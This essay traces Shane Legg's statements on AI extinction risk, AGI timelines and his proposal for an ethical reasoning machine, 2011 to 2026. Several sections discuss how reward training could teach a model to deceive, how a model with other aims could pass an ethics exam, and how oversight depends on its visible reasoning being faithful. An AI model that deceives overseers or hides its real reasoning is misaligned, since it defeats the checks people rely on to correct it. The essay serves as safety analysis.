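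Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), told its supporters after the sale that Legg "takes AI risks quite seriously". He thought several people at DeepMind cared about safety but that Legg had written the most about it. He mentioned Legg's thesis and Legg's earlier thoughts on how to fund safe AGI, so his remark is better evidence of Legg's views before DeepMind than of his views in 2014.

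### Warnings without a number

In the October 2023 podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for AI safety or for AI capabilities. Legg did not know. He had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind, but few researchers wanted to work on it. DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, would only take the job part-time because he feared that dropping his capabilities research would harm his career. Legg thought DeepMind had given AGI safety some credibility. He accepted that the company had also sped up AI, though perhaps only a bit, since other groups would soon have had many of the same ideas.

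Legg led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. According to TIME, he often told job applicants how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Legg signed it, according to the host of *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that rebroadcast the Patel interview. His signature shows that he still took extinction seriously, but it reveals almost nothing about how likely he thought it was. Scott Aaronson, whose figure that year was 2%, also signed,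 as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom ControlAI quotes as saying in 2024 that he really put the existential threat at more than 50%. The statement was also milder than what Legg had told Kruel, because it placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas he had ranked it first.

In 2023, Legg told TIME he thought there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend. This is the nearest he has come to a new estimate, but the other 30% is not his p(doom). If nobody has built AGI by 2028, the problem could still be unsolved without having killed anyone. An AGI built without a solution might behave well anyway, or be too weak to wipe out humanity.

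Combining the 30% with Legg's 50% chance of AGI by 2028 does not help much. If the two were independent, there would be a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of AGI arriving by 2028 with the problem unsolved. But they are unlikely to be independent, because the same research could hasten both AGI and the solution. The chance that the problem is unsolved given AGI by 2028 could be anywhere from zero, if it remains unsolved only when AGI is late, to 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%, if it remains unsolved only when AGI is early. That range includes his entire 2011 range, and it still leaves out the chance that an unsolved problem leads to extinction.

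He sounded more hopeful than in 2011, telling TIME that the problem "may not be as hard as we think". He thought later work had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not changed their views in response. If he still had an estimate of extinction risk, it had probably fallen. But it could have fallen well below 50% and still been within his 2011 range, and TIME reports that he still acknowledged enormous risks.

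In April 2025 Legg and many co-authors published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on preventing harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole. The paper treats the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear case of severe harm but does not estimate how likely it is.

In December 2025, Legg told the mathematician Hannah Fry that his main focus was now what happens if AGI arrives and is "reasonably safe". They were speaking on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He wanted to know how people would share wealth once their labour was worth less, and whether such a machine would be conscious. He went on to discuss safety at length, so his new focus doesn't mean he thought that problem was solved.

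Legg's most recent remarks date from September 2026, when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays about a world with AGI. Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The directors' opening essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg also told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called on companies to release their most advanced models more slowly, without pausing altogether, and Legg thought this "worth considering". Three years earlier, when Patel asked whether developers should pause or slow down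 unless they had met set safety standards, Legg had called the idea sensible but hard to make concrete.

| When and to whom | Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, Kruel | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| 2023, TIME | 70% | Solving the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended by 2028 |
| 2023, Patel | 50% | AGI by 2028 |
| January 2025, quoted by ControlAI | 50% | AGI within the next three years |
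| December 2025, Fry | 50% | Minimal AGI by 2028 |
| September 2026, Financial Times | 50% | Minimal AGI by 2028 |

The missing number is weak evidence of what Legg thinks. A high figure from one of Google's most senior AI scientists would embarrass the company, and a low one would lead people to ask how he knew. Still, he now has an obvious place to publish an estimate, the new institute for exploring AGI. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) quotes its directors as expecting contributors to disagree and to "likely change their minds" as evidence comes in.

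### The proposal for an ethical machine

Legg's views on how to make AGI safe have changed more visibly. In 2011 he expected abstract analysis of safety to be shaky until researchers understood AGI better. By 2023 he had his own proposal, which he told Patel might be "slightly naive".

Legg argued that containing or limiting a very capable system probably would not work, so the system itself would have to be ethical. He compared a language model's ordinary output to a person "blurting out the first thing" that comes to mind, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking. Developers already tried to improve these first reactions through training, for example by rewarding answers that people preferred. Legg thought this helped, but he likened it to training oneself out of a bad habit. A model can encounter far more situations than its developers can correct one by one.

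He wanted the machine to use System 2, Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Faced with a difficult decision, it would go through four steps:

1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. It uses its model of the world to predict what each action would lead to.
3. It judges the actions and their consequences by the ethical principles that people have given it.
4. It takes the most ethical action.

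Legg gave Fry the example of a lie that would save a man from people who intend to kill him. A machine with a simple rule against lying would tell the truth. A machine that followed Legg's procedure would also consider lying, foresee that the truth would get the man killed, and conclude that it ought to lie. Legg thought that a machine that reasoned this way could in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its principles more consistently. He also hoped that its ethics would improve as its intelligence grew.

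In a short talk in December 2023, Legg called this "the obvious thing" and invited his audience to tell him afterwards why it was a terrible idea. He said a safe AGI should be at least as ethical, and as well aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person.

Patel had already given Legg one reason. He said that people who worry about AI accept that it will be able to predict the effects of its actions, but fear that it will care about the wrong ones. Better planning would only help such a machine achieve its goals, so the hard part is to give it the right values and be confident that it has them.

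Legg first answered that the machine would also need a very good understanding of ethics, and that people would have to tell it which values to follow. He said that once it had good values it should keep them, because undermining them would be inconsistent with them. When Patel asked how it would learn them in the first place, Legg replied, "Yeah, that's the challenge."

He then split the challenge into parts. Developers would train the machine on books, papers and lectures until it understood human ethics at least as well as a very good ethicist. Society, with the help of ethicists, would choose the principles the machine should follow. Legg doubted that there was an optimal set, but he was "pretty sure" people could find one that led to much better behaviour than "so-called doomers" feared. Engineers would then build the machine to analyse every decision by those principles, and people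 would check its reasoning.

Patel asked why a machine that had read everything, and so understood Maoist ethics as well, would follow the chosen principles instead. Legg said that people would specify the principles and check that the machine kept to them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. Patel asked whether rewarding the machine whenever it seemed to comply might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that this kind of training had "some dangerous aspects". He thought it more robust to question the machine at length about ethics before releasing it, and afterwards to have people constantly review its decisions and the reasoning behind them.

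Patel's objection still stands. Legg explained how a machine could come to understand good values and how people might notice if it did not act on them, but he did not explain what would make it hold them. A machine with other aims could pass an ethics exam, just as a dishonest person can. The proposal therefore depends on people checking the machine's reasoning, which works only if the reasoning they read is what actually produces its decisions. Legg recognised this when he spoke to Fry, and wanted researchers to verify that the visible reasoning was accurate and to look inside the system for its real intentions.

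By then the first half of his proposal had largely come about. He pointed out to Fry that AI models now reasoned step by step before answering, and that people could watch them do it with ethical questions. But developers may not keep that reasoning readable. In one of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, the Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan urge them to do so. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of Legg's Financial Times interview, they warn of a decline in transparency in OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Shah and Dragan think that competition may weaken companies' incentive to be transparent and that regulation could help. If they are right, developers could lose the ability to check a model's reasoning, which Legg's answer to Patel depends on.

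The proposal is more consistent with what Legg told Kruel than it may seem, because by 2023 he thought large language models had provided the concrete idea of AGI that researchers had lacked. He also still rejected the demand for proof. "You can't guarantee everything," he told Fry, and compared AI to surgery, which no honest surgeon would call completely safe. Developers would have to weigh benefits against risks, monitor their systems, and withdraw them if they failed too often. This approach is reasonable for most failures but does not work for human extinction, the risk he was estimating in 2011, because nobody would be left to withdraw the system.

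### Minimal AGI and the first year

Legg's extinction estimate starts from the arrival of "something like human level AI", so its meaning depends on what he would count as human-level AI. His forecast of when it will arrive has hardly changed. In 2011 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2023 he told Patel the same about AGI. ControlAI's page quotes him as writing in January 2025 that the forecast "still seems about right to me" and that it now meant a 50% chance within three years.

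To keep the same odds for so long, Legg must have become more confident that AGI was close. The log-normal curve in his December 2011 blog post gives about a 36% chance of arrival by 2025 and 57% by 2028. Once 2025 came without AGI, the same curve would give a chance of (0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about a third, that it would arrive by 2028, but Legg stayed at a half. Presumably the progress he had seen since 2011 made him more confident, and it could also have changed his view of the danger in either direction.

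By December 2025 he was calling the event "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. He contrasted it with "full AGI", which would also match the most exceptional human achievements, such as new theories in physics or great symphonies. He estimated the gap between them at three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

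He also proposed a test for minimal AGI. Researchers would give a system thousands of tasks, and it would have to do as well as people typically do on every one. A team with full access to the system's inner workings would then spend a month or more looking for any ordinary cognitive task it failed. If they found none, Legg would say that minimal AGI had arrived for practical purposes. The test would date the start of the one-year window much more precisely than "something like human level AI", though he devised it long after he gave the estimate.

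Legg seems to regard minimal AGI and the human-level AI of 2011 as the same event. He has kept the same date and odds, and he presented the 2025 figures as a restatement of the old forecast. The definition of AGI he gave Patel in 2023 is nearly identical to his later definition of minimal AGI, so at least since 2023 he has not weakened the definition to keep the date.

What he meant in 2011 is less certain. The Oxford survey's definition, which Kruel left out of his question, was closer to full AGI because it required scientific creativity. Even now Legg is associated with two different standards, since the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

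If Legg meant minimal AGI, and it arrives in 2028, his percentages apply to roughly the following year. If he meant full AGI, and it takes another three to six years, they apply to roughly a year starting between 2031 and 2034. In that case, the combined estimate of a 2.5–25% risk of extinction by about 2029 would be wrong, because it assumes that his 50% chance by 2028 and his extinction estimate refer to the same event.

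The choice also affects how dangerous the first year would be. On Legg's timetable, no machine can match the best human minds in every field until at least a year after minimal AGI, but he expects progress to be uneven. He told Fry that AI already surpassed everyone at languages and general knowledge while failing at simple visual tasks, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Minimal AGI requires a machine to have no such gaps, so the first one will probably be far better than people at many other things. A machine might even become dangerous before it could read a diagram, so a catastrophe could happen before Legg's year began.

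Legg has become more confident that machines will go far beyond human intelligence. In 2011 he allowed that rapid self-improvement might be impossible. In 2025 he gave Fry a physical argument that human intelligence is not the upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts and its signals travel at about 30 metres a second, while a data centre can use 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light, an advantage of about ten million times in both power and speed. The argument shows that the brain is nowhere near a physical limit, but more power and speed do not produce more intelligence without the right algorithms. Legg still listed how quickly superintelligence would follow as an open question, and an estimate of extinction risk within one year depends heavily on the answer.

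In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网 reports that Legg found the latest models impressive but did not think they met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He still gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, so by his reckoning the year covered by his extinction estimate had not yet started.
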